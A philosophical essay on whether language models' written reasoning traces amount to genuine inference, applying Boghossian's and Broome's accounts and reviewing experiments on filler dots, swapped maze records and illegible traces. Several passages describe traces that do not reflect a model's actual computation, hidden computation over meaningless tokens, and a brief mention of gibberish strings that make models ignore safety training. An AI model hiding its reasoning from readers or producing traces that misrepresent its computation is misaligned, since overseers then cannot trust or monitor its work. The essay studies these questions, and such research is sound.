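# Written step-by-step reasoning in language models as a candidate for person-level inference

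## How a written trace is produced and what person-level inference is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked a question, current models often write several lines of working, sometimes many pages, before they answer. The working reads like a person's, in that it gives reasons, reaches intermediate results and joins them with "so" and "therefore". Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Here, "trace" means whatever a model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer, which leaves open whether the text is reasoning.

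Philosophers use "inference" to mean a thinker drawing a conclusion from premises. Whether a model does this when it writes its trace depends on how it produces the text and on what counts as drawing a conclusion.

### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, most of which are larger than a letter and smaller than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and notes that similar strings can be split differently, so "123" may be one token while "124" is two. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, weighted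 by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, h, into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax((W h + b) / τ)

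Training has fixed the numbers in W, b and the layers. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and add to one. The user can set the temperature, τ, and a low value concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores.

One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces only this list of probabilities for the next token. The program draws a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It produces both the trace and the final answer this way.

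### What one pass leaves for the next

Each token a model writes becomes an input to all later forward passes. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds to what it was when you entered the room. Between resets, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results because you would need them after the next reset. You might also do several sums in your head and write only the last result, so the board would not show everything you did.

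The comparison is good but misleads on one point. Programs save time by keeping a key-value cache instead of recomputing everything at each step. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), this cache holds vectors called keys and values for all past tokens at every layer. The keys govern how strongly later positions draw on a token, and the values are the information they draw. These vectors can contain results that appear nowhere in the text. For example, if the layers compute the last digit of a product while processing the question, a later pass can retrieve that digit through attention even though the model never wrote it.

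Levy and colleagues still call the tokens the only thing that persists, and in one sense they are right, because anyone with the model and the text could recompute the cache exactly. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as an internal state that absorbs the whole history of inputs, using the fact that a new token does not alter the vectors at earlier positions. The two descriptions are compatible. The person at the whiteboard loses her mental arithmetic for good, whereas the model can reuse its earlier unwritten computations, unchanged, at every step. Given the model, the text determines this unwritten information, but someone who only reads the text cannot see it.

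Some information reaches later passes only through the written token. The activations before the draw determine the probabilities of the possible tokens, but not which one is drawn, unless the temperature is so low that the most probable token is always chosen. The same limit applies to any result that forms only at the top of the stack. In Krishnamurthy's equations, each layer reads from the layer below it, at the same position and at earlier ones, so such a result can enter the next pass only through the drawn token, which is fed in at the bottom.

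### From prompting to reasoning models

The practice of having language models write steps before answering began with prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution showed that 2 cans of 3 are 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The question then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only Roger's total. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

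With eight such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces that ended in a correct answer and found the steps sound in all but two, where the model reached the right number by coincidence. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

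Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the company trained o1 on its own traces using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The accuracy of o1 also rose with the amount of computation it used before answering.

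The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Levy and colleagues count it among the models whose training optimizes only the final answer and leaves the trace free to take any form that helps. Such training doesn't directly reward valid inferences in the trace, though it may reward them indirectly if they are the most reliable way to reach a right answer. Producing a trace is now routine, and users of several recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, cannot turn it off, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for the models.

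### Raw traces and summaries

Users often see a summary instead of the raw trace. In 2024, OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw trace and show a model-generated summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the trace available for monitoring, which in its view required not training the trace to follow company policy or users' preferences. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. No setting now gives users Claude's raw trace. A separate model writes the summary, which recent versions hide unless the user asks for it. Google also describes the "thought summaries" of its Gemini models as condensed versions of the raw text.

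One exception is gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. Developers have access to the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them not to show it to end users.

The difference matters for any argument that relies on a trace's wording, because a "therefore" in a summary may have been added by the summarizer. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, in May 2026, the company published what it called a "rewritten summary" of the trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that two human experts had produced the summary with the help of another model. Outside researchers who want to alter a step and observe the result mostly need models they can run themselves. Those who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that findings from small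 open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

### Inference as something a person does

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from a small case. On waking, he recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet, and this affects his choice of shoes. What did he do when he drew that conclusion?

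Inferring a thought from earlier ones takes more than having it after them, or even having it because they caused it. Boghossian borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in which I see Aline, come to believe that I see her, drop my coffee as a result, and end up believing that my shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the last, but nobody would say that I inferred the stain from Aline's presence. This might be because the causal route through the coffee is indirect, but a direct route isn't enough either. In Boghossian's second example, a habitual depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly and directly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, yet the depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

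Boghossian thinks the missing element is in a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a thinker infers when she judges something to be so because she is aware of other truths "as providing a justification for it". Boghossian relaxes this so that people can infer from false premises and can infer badly. He keeps the taking condition, which is that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason.

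On this view, inference is person-level, meaning that it belongs to the whole thinker, whom others can ask for reasons. Subpersonal processes, by contrast, go on in some part of the thinker. Depth perception is a standard example. When a person sees that a tree is behind a house, a vision scientist may describe her brain as inferring distance from cues such as overlap and relative size, but she has not drawn a conclusion herself.

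Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, adds a practical sign of the difference. Others can call you hasty or biased if you make a bad inference, but misreading the emotion on someone's face is closer to a perceptual illusion, because you don't carry out the process that produces the judgment.

In a language model, the forward pass seems to be the counterpart of the visual system. The layers operate on vectors inside the model, and no one can ask a layer for its reasons. The trace is a better candidate for person-level inference because it consists of sentences, some are given as grounds for others, and the model goes on to use it. Anyone who defines inference as conscious can dismiss this candidate quickly, since Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Boghossian does restrict his topic to conscious, voluntary reasoning, but he does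 so to mark out his subject. His examples depend on the relation between the thinker and her grounds, which one can look for separately from consciousness.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think this standard is too intellectual, since it excludes unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do. Millière and Buckner describe the alternatives. Nicholas Shea, for instance, distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents, such as a learned disposition to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from those that apply the same procedure whatever the content, as the rule behind the rain example does.

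There is evidence for the second kind in the type of network that language models use. One such network, trained on small symbolic programs, learned to follow chains of variable assignments by a procedure that worked regardless of the particular variables or values. This is good evidence that something inference-like can happen below the person level. It does not show whether anyone takes one thing to support another, and Millière and Buckner themselves call the case for reasoning in the demanding sense "somewhat tenuous".

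### Doing a task that calls for inference

Language models solve problems that people solve by inferring, but this does not show that the models infer, because different systems can perform the same task in different ways. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers without holding anything as a premise. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that carries on an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. Quanta Magazine describes a real case from the 1990s, when brute-force search beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which surprised people who had assumed that playing so well required something more like human thought.

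A model's name does not show whether it reasons, either. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for naming part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing the label. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and "reasoning model" could be one of them.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that, because developers train models to predict the next token, models only predict and cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. A training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Language models are also not Blockheads, hypothetical systems that look up every response in a stored table, since they write text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorize only part of that data. Neither the task nor the training method settles whether a model reasons, so we have to examine the steps.

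### A specimen

Suppose that someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and it writes the following.

> 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. Therefore 408.

The trace leaves out much of the work. It doesn't state that 24 is 20 + 4, and it has no line "340 + 68". If the model added those numbers, it did so within its forward passes. The passes also produced the products 340 and 68 without any written working. The program drew the word "Therefore" before "408" was in the text, and that word was then part of the input from which the next pass produced the number.

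A person could write this same line in different circumstances. A pupil who does not know the product might work it out on paper, and she would be inferring 408 as she wrote. Her teacher, who already knew the answer, might write the steps on the board to show how he once got it, and he would be reporting an earlier inference. A typesetter might set the line for a textbook without following it, and would be neither inferring nor reporting an inference. Which of these people does the model resemble?

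The 408 may not depend on the 340 and the 68. If the model had settled on its answer before writing anything, the trace would be at best a report, and some experiments suggest that many written steps don't affect the answer. But even if the answer does depend on the written steps, that doesn't settle whether the model is more like the pupil or more like a program that Levy and colleagues describe. The program lists the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is computed from all the earlier ones. To reach 42, it has to read 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 from its own previous output, but nobody is inclined to say that it took those numbers as its reasons for 42.

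## Reasoning as an operation on marked contents

The Oxford philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, developed in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) and related papers, is definite enough to apply to a trace line by line. Like Boghossian, Broome thinks that reasoning requires following a rule, and that one thought causing another is not enough. Broome tries to analyse rule-following, which Boghossian ended up treating as impossible to analyse further.

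### Contents and marks

Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, describes someone who believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. She then sees a platypus lay an egg and comes to believe that platypuses lay eggs. Together, the two beliefs cause a third, that platypuses are not mammals. Platypuses are in fact mammals, but people can reason from a false premise. This is reasoning if she derives the content of the new belief, the proposition she comes to believe, from the contents of the first two. She would do so using modus ponens, the rule for getting from p and "if p then q" to q. She need not be able to state the rule, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

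The rule can't work on contents alone, because different attitudes can have the same content. In *Responses*, Broome (2016) imagines that you intend to raise money for famine relief and think a sponsored marathon would be the best way. You can derive an intention to run one. If you merely believed that you would raise the money, you would not normally derive that intention, although the belief has the same content as the intention to raise the money.

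Broome's *Replies* (2015) gives a sharper example. Someone believes that she will visit Venice and that, if she does, people selling handbags will pester her, so she can rightly conclude that they will pester her. Now suppose that she intends to visit Venice, still believes the conditional, and concludes by intending that they pester her. The propositions are the same, but the reasoning is plainly bad. Broome admits that he missed this for some time because he had been thinking of cases like buying a ticket to Venice, where the version with intentions looks like correct modus ponens. It looks correct because buying a ticket is a means of getting there, but the reasoner would have to believe that as a further premise.

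Broome therefore pairs each content with a mark, which is the type of attitude the person has towards it, and calls the pair a marked content. For beliefs, modus ponens becomes:

from ⟨p; belief⟩ and ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, derive ⟨q; belief⟩

On Broome's account, reasoning is an operation on marked contents that follows a rule and ends in a new attitude. He discusses only conscious reasoning, though he supposes there is also an unconscious kind. As with Boghossian's account, the conditions other than consciousness can be tested separately.

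Language can show the mark, mostly through grammatical mood. The indicative marks belief, and the interrogative marks asking. Broome's example for desire is Robert Browning's "Oh to be in England". English has no dependable marker for intention, so "I shall attend the conference" can express a plan or a prediction.

### What following a rule consists in

If you ask one person to pick a number at random and another to add 68 and 57, both may say 125. Each is disposed to give that answer. In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) says the difference is that the second person's answer seems right to her. By this he means she recognizes that the answer could be wrong and that it makes sense to check it, whereas the first person has nothing to check. If she checked and it no longer seemed right, she would give it up. She may be so confident that she never checks, and she need not feel anything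 in particular.

An answer seems right relative to some rule, and it can seem right while being wrong. Broome's account can therefore count mistaken reasoning as reasoning. A trace with the line "17 × 4 = 78" that ended in 418 would be bad arithmetic, but its author could still have reasoned, either by making a slip in applying a good rule or by carefully applying a bad one.

Broome takes a difficulty from Wittgenstein. If whatever seems right to me is right, then no rule is guiding me. Broome responds with the example of a person adding a long column of figures. Her total seems right, but she suspects a slip and adds the column again, perhaps several times. The right answer by her own rule is the one that would come up frequently, and seem right, if she kept repeating the sum. Broome calls this tendency her steady disposition. If no answer would be stable, she has no standard to meet.

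This is easier to test on a language model than on a person, because a program can ask the model the same question hundreds of times with no record of earlier attempts. If the model writes 408 in most runs and 398 in a few, its own dispositions provide a standard by which 398 is a mistake. But stability isn't enough, because a model asked for a random number might also favour one number even though no answer is correct. The model must also be disposed to give up a faulty step, and testing that requires experiments on how models correct themselves.

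Boghossian objects that a disposition only gives us some thoughts causing others, and the account was supposed to improve on that. Broome replies that all human action consists of dispositions playing out in circumstances. When you sign a letter, subpersonal processes determine exactly how your fingers move, but you still sign it. He grants that this may still seem paradoxical. I think anyone who accepts his reply cannot dismiss a model's reasoning trace just because fixed weights cause every token.

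### Saying things to oneself

Many of Broome's examples are sentences that a person says to herself, so they look like a reasoning trace. But in his account the sentences only call marked contents to mind, which she might have done without words. Broome insists that she then operates on meanings and not on the symbols that represent them, though he is willing to call the operation computational.

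Broome's claim concerns the rule that the thinker follows, so a model could operate on meanings even though its layers transform vectors that stand for tokens. A description of a brain at that level would not mention meanings either. The pupil's rule is about numbers, so if she writes "three hundred and forty" instead of "340", she should still get 408. If she writes "840", she should get a different answer, although the page looks almost the same. In the sense that matters here, a model operates on meanings to the extent that its next steps change with the meaning of what it has written and not with the wording. Experiments with meaningless steps test part of this.

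The model may also depend more on the written line than Broome's reasoner does. She believes that platypuses lay eggs before she says so, and the sentence reminds her. A model may write 340 without having reached that number earlier. This doesn't disqualify the model, because Broome lets the person adding the column use pencil and paper, or even a calculator.

### The specimen, line by line

The trace for 17 × 24 was:

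> 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. Therefore 408.

"17 × 24" names a number. It is not a sentence, so it expresses no proposition and has no marker. A reader can expand it to "What is 17 × 24?", which is marked as a question and sets the task without supplying a premise.

"17 × 20 = 340" fits the scheme much better. Its content is the proposition that 17 × 20 = 340, its indicative form is the marker for belief, and the rule is multiplication. The resulting attitude would be a belief in that proposition. The trace shows no working, but Broome doesn't require any. Someone who knows her tables says that 9 × 6 is 54 without working it out, and she is still following the rule of multiplication, since she could check the answer by subtracting 6 from 60. The same analysis applies to "17 × 4 = 68".

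"Therefore 408" needs expanding again, to the proposition that 17 × 24 = 408. "Therefore" indicates a conclusion, and the mark is belief. Written out in full, the step is:

from ⟨17 × 20 = 340; belief⟩, ⟨17 × 4 = 68; belief⟩ and ⟨24 = 20 + 4; belief⟩, derive ⟨17 × 24 = 408; belief⟩

The model never wrote the third premise. Broome allows for implicit premises, so the model might hold it without writing it. Or it might follow a narrower rule that doesn't require the premise: to multiply by a two-digit number, add the product for the tens to the product for the units. The text is the same in both cases, but one could tell them apart by giving the model a different split, such as 17 × 12 = 204 taken twice, and seeing whether it still reaches 408.

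Traces are often less tidy than this one. Suppose that the model had continued:

> Maybe it's 398? Suppose it is. Then 398 is a multiple of 17. But 17 × 23 = 391, and the next multiple is 408, so it's not 398. I'll check the last digit too.

Broome's worked examples are mostly about beliefs and intentions, but his scheme extends to these lines. "Suppose" marks a supposition, and "398 is a multiple of 17" inherits that mark, although it has the same indicative form as "17 × 23 = 391", which the model puts forward outright. The difference shows in how the model uses the sentence later. If it went on to treat "398 is a multiple of 17" as an established fact, it would have lost track of the mark.

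"Maybe 398?" could express a question, a weak belief that the answer is 398, or a full belief that it might be. "I'll check the last digit too", which has the silent marker, could express an intention to check or a prediction that a check comes next. A person who intends to do something normally also believes that she will do it, but a system trained to predict text might write the sentence based on the prediction alone.

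So the text mostly gives the contents, and it narrows the rules to a set of candidates. The attitudes are harder to identify, because grammatical mood indicates a speech act, and indicates an attitude only through that act. Broome remembers a school notice announcing that "All gentlemen will take changed exercise this afternoon". The sentence was indicative, but it gave an instruction and asserted nothing. The typesetter's "17 × 20 = 340" is also indicative, and expresses no belief of his. To credit the model with a belief, we would want to see it rely on 17 × 20 = 340 in other tasks and give up a product like that when shown an error. Whether models have beliefs in this sense is disputed, and can't be settled from the line alone.

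The same gap affects the rule. "408" could seem right relative to multiplication, or relative to the rule of writing whatever a worked solution would have at this point. Broome points out that you can follow a rule without thinking you have any reason to, as when you avoid the lines while walking along the pavement. When you reason about what is true, he adds, you also come to believe the conclusion the rule leads you to. That belief would distinguish a model doing arithmetic from one that is only imitating worked solutions.

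### Pettit on what controls the step

The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees with much of this but holds that a reasoner must also have a belief about how her propositions are related, such as the belief that the premises imply the conclusion. He holds that this belief controls her reasoning. If he is right, a model that infers 408 needs both beliefs about products and a belief that those products imply the answer.

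Broome concedes that people who reason to a belief may always have a linking belief of this kind, since one can treat their disposition to derive the conclusion as an implicit belief that it follows. But he denies that the linking belief makes the process reasoning. Human beings have two legs and a right to vote, he says, but having two legs doesn't give them the right. The disposition to follow the rule controls the process, and it is unclear how a belief could, since beliefs mostly represent how things are.

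His best argument comes from practical reasoning. In the famine-relief case, the belief linking the contents would be that if you will raise the money, and running a marathon is the best way to raise it, then you will run a marathon. That belief could as easily lead you to predict that you will run as to intend to. Putting the marks into the belief doesn't help, because "if ⟨you will raise money; intention⟩, then ..." isn't something anyone can believe. You could instead believe that rationality requires the new intention, but practical reasoning doesn't depend on that belief, because children reason from ends to means before they have a concept of rationality.

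Pettit also asks how an answer seems when it seems right. It can't seem to the person adding the column that she would get the same total again and again, because she isn't thinking about that. Broome agrees, and thinks it seems to her that her answer conforms to addition. In his view, her steady disposition determines what conforming amounts to in her case, but she doesn't have that disposition in mind. Pettit thinks she can intend to follow a rule only if it is fairly determinate and readable to her. Broome thinks she only has to be able to pick the rule out, for instance by the name "addition", just as a traveller can choose to go calmly without knowing what that will involve at each stage.

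The disagreement affects which evidence counts. If a model said "yes" when asked whether 340 and 68 give the product, that would be some evidence of Pettit's linking belief. It would be weaker evidence of Broome's disposition, which does not include a disposition to say, when asked, that the conclusion follows. A model might agree that a step is good without being able to take it, or give a bad description of a step it does take.

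### Whether reasoning needs a point

McHugh and Way raise a different problem in *Broome on Reasoning*. Broome holds that reasoning is correct when rationality permits you to base your new attitude on the old ones. But if reasoning is only operating on marked contents by a rule, it is unclear why those permissions should determine whether it is done well. The standards for building a house come from what houses are for, roughly shelter, and McHugh and Way think reasoning also has a point, which is to get things right. On their view, good reasoning takes you from correct attitudes to a correct attitude, other things equal, and you must be in a position to be sensitive to the fact that it does.

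Broome answers with an example about choosing where to eat lunch. You may permissibly intend to eat at Carla's, which is to the left, or at Mario's, which is to the right. If you intend to eat at Carla's, reasoning should get you to intend to turn left. Yet intending to turn right is also permissible taken by itself, so the aim of acquiring correct attitudes doesn't favour either turn. You need an intention that fits the one you already have. Broome accepts that he has not worked out how his permissions relate to the requirements of rationality, and calls this a serious gap.

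Broome seems to win the exchange about lunch, and his point also applies to models trained only on their final answers. The reward gives the process something like a point, which is to get right answers, but it also goes to a trace that reaches the right number by coincidence. McHugh and Way would not count that as good reasoning either, because of their sensitivity condition. They and Broome also agree about a harder example, in which someone writes down the basic axioms of arithmetic and then "therefore Goldbach's conjecture", an unproved claim about even numbers. Even if the conjecture does follow from the axioms, she is reasoning badly, because she has no grasp of how it follows.

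### Operation, expression or form

Writing the trace could be the operation that Broome describes. The text on the screen cannot be, and neither can the pupil's page, because reasoning is a process and a page is only a record or an aid. As the model writes, the earlier lines would serve as premises, and the forward passes that lead to 408 would derive it from them. This would require that 408 depend on what "340" and "68" mean, that the model be ready to give up a faulty step, and that it end up believing the answer.

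The trace might instead express an operation inside the network. The model would derive 408 from its beliefs about the two products, and the written lines would put those beliefs into words. Changing "340" in the trace might then make no difference to the answer, since the derivation would use the unwritten beliefs. But the lines would have to match that operation to express it. If the model remembered that 17 × 24 is 408, then "17 × 20 = 340" would be true but would express no part of how the model reached its answer.

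Or the trace may have only the form of reasoning, like the typesetter's line. The specimen does have that form, once a reader expands two fragments and adds that 24 is 20 + 4, but the text alone can't show more than this. An experimenter who wants to show that writing the trace is the operation has to change the lines and see what happens to the answer. Showing that the trace expresses an operation requires finding the beliefs and the derivation outside the text. The results could differ from line to line. For example, a model might retrieve 340 from memory and then compute 408 from what it has written.

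## Whether the meaning of the written steps does any work

If a model works out 408 from what "340" and "68" mean, it should do worse when something meaningless replaces them. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and some models did just as well.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small language model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, add up to zero in every column, ignoring carried tens. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because both columns add up to 10. With twelve strings of three digits each, a model that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing. A model given a row of dots between the puzzle and the answer got 100%, after a fifth as many passes through the training data.

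The dots help because each one gives the network another position to compute at. No sum depends on the result of another, so the layers can add one pair of strings at the first dot and another pair at the second, then compare every sum with the rest of the list.

The model needed special training to use the dots in place of written steps. Half its training examples had dots, and the other half had the pair sums written out. When trained with dots alone, it stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen strings, no better than without them. It also didn't learn to use the dots from examples in which some steps depended on the results of earlier ones. The dots could replace written steps only after the model had seen steps that it could carry out in parallel.

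Some recent models gain from filler, though in 2024 the effect seemed confined to the laboratory because Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on ordinary tests. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions followed by dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet. Neither model had been trained to use filler, though the prompt included five examples with it. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

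Brauer and her colleagues then examined what the network computed at the dots by applying the model's final scoring step to vectors from intermediate layers. In the two-fact sums, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the top layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the total did not. In a simpler task, they copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one question into another. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer that fitted the first question's fact.

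So the computation over the dots has contents that affect the answer, even though the dots themselves mean nothing. The model can't be operating on the written text here, but it could still be operating on contents it hasn't written down, which Broome's account allows.

### Records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used steps that look meaningful but describe a different problem. They trained models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a search record in the format of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. The record lists squares as the algorithm considers them, with their distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. One model learned from correct records. Another learned from the same mazes and correct paths, each paired with a record from a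 different maze.

A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. One trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped records solved 83.3%, although none of its correct solutions came with a valid record. Two more models were trained on mazes with loops, one with correct records and one with swapped records. The one trained on swapped records solved 95% of unfamiliar cave-like mazes, compared with 62% for the other.

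The swapped model can't have learned to get the route from the record, because the records it was trained on were unrelated to their mazes. It had to find the route in its unwritten computation, and writing the record may have allowed more of that computation, as the dots did. But the model trained on correct records is a different model and could have learned to use their meaning.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that when that model's path was right, its record was valid 97.7% of the time. They stress that the figure would be 100% if validity and correctness went together. In a similar model with less training data, the figure fell to 52% on the hardest mazes. However, their check rejects a record for a single illegal move, and a record can run to thousands of tokens. An invalid record doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored its search, just as a pupil who makes one slip in a long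 search and still finds the way out may have relied on that search.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the meaning of the steps has no effect. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the training records, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that traces need to be consistent, not correct. Another explanation is that a model trained mostly on correct records comes to rely on them, so a few irrelevant ones reduce its accuracy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

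### Traces that become hard to read

Training that rewards only the answer can leave the trace hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's traces tended to mix English and Chinese. The company used extra data and filtering to reduce this in the R1 model it released.

A mixed-language trace may be hard to read without losing any meaning. A model could also develop its own notation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, mention early signs that models form shortcuts that gain meaning through repeated use. If a model regularly wrote some odd string for a carried digit, and later passes used it as one, the string would have a meaning even if no reader could work it out.

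The maze models show the opposite combination, a readable but wrong trace. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model trained on mazes with loops further reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, the share of valid traces stayed at about 98%. Rewarding answers can therefore weaken the link between a correct trace and a correct answer, but doesn't always.

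### Mumbling and retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group ran the maze experiments, compares traces to words that you mumble to jog your memory. It barely matters what the words are, as long as they shake the right thing loose. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace fills the model's context with text that makes a correct answer more likely to come next. Valmeekam and colleagues express a similar idea, which they call speculative, as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

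P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

The inequality can hold even if A is unreadable. They point out that strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training. But the inequality also holds when A is a correct intermediate result and the model uses it as one. It describes how a helpful trace changes the probabilities without explaining why.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning traces. They argue that the names give users false confidence and have led researchers to treat a longer trace as a sign of harder thinking. In the maze experiments, the length of the model's trace had almost no linear correlation with the length of the search that A\* needed. Their claim concerns only whether a reader can interpret the raw tokens, and they exempt research into how the tokens help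 the model.

One of their arguments concerns a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote "aha". A person might say this when she suddenly realizes something, but they hold that a model has no internal state that could change in that way, and that the only difference in its next pass is one more token of input. They overlook the unwritten results in the cache. The layers could represent that an earlier line was wrong, and this could be what made "aha" likely. The way models work doesn't rule this out, though the word alone doesn't show that it happened.

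### Whether newer models are different

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a sceptical 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple problems. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer Kambhampati, because a model that solves every puzzle might still make no use of what its steps mean.

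The broader worry that small open models may be a poor guide to the best current ones does apply to the maze results, which came mainly from models with about 380 million parameters. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model about twenty times that size, but it is still small by the standards of 2026.

Older commercial models didn't benefit from filler but several newer ones do, so the trend is the opposite of the one feared. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model released in January 2026, with its usual trace switched off. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 46% on systems of equations and from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts. When they told it not to reason in words, it wrote the filler itself in most attempts and still improved. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 raised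 Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. These tests show that recent models can compute over meaningless tokens, but not what Kimi K2.5 does when it writes its usual trace.

### The case for simulated reasoning

Kempt, a philosopher, and Lavie, a computer scientist, think the whole dispute uses the wrong standard for reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that this can be purely behavioural. Children learn to reason by copying others before they grasp any principles, and adults often rely on rules of thumb they can't justify. If imitating thinking out loud lets a model solve problems and correct itself, they count the imitation as reasoning.

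They admit that this kind of reasoning is brittle. It lacks common sense and any grounding in experience, and an error in one step can carry through to the answer. They also doubt that traces usually express an underlying symbolic process.

The definition is too broad for deciding whether a model makes inferences, because it is based on what the model achieves and how closely its steps resemble a person's. The model trained on swapped records solves mazes and writes what looks like a search, but that search doesn't correspond to any maze it was given. Kempt and Lavie also make the stronger claim that models learn from their own output, which can be true only if what a model writes affects what it does next. Their admission about wrong steps also implies this effect, since an error can carry through only if later steps use it.

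### From dots to words

The filler results show that meaningless tokens can help, so a gain in accuracy from a trace isn't enough to show that its meaning matters. But meaningful tokens may still help through their meaning. Someone working out 17 × 24 in her head might hum, and the humming might help by giving her time. That wouldn't show that writing down 340 helps her only by giving her time.

There is some evidence that written steps do more than dots. Steps improve accuracy on many ordinary tests, including tests on which filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, so extra passes can't be the whole explanation for those models. Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written steps on the systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread over the filler in much the same order in which they form within a single pass, whereas with written steps, each value appeared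 just before the model wrote it. This fits a model that works out a value, writes it down and uses it for the next step, but the model could also have computed and written each value without using it later. Brauer and colleagues caution that they made the comparison visually and on a single task.

### Rewording a step and changing what it means

A better experiment would vary wording and meaning separately. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a measure for part of this. Let p(· | x) be the model's probabilities for the next token after a text x, and let t be a change to the text that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such t,

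distance(p(· | x), p(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

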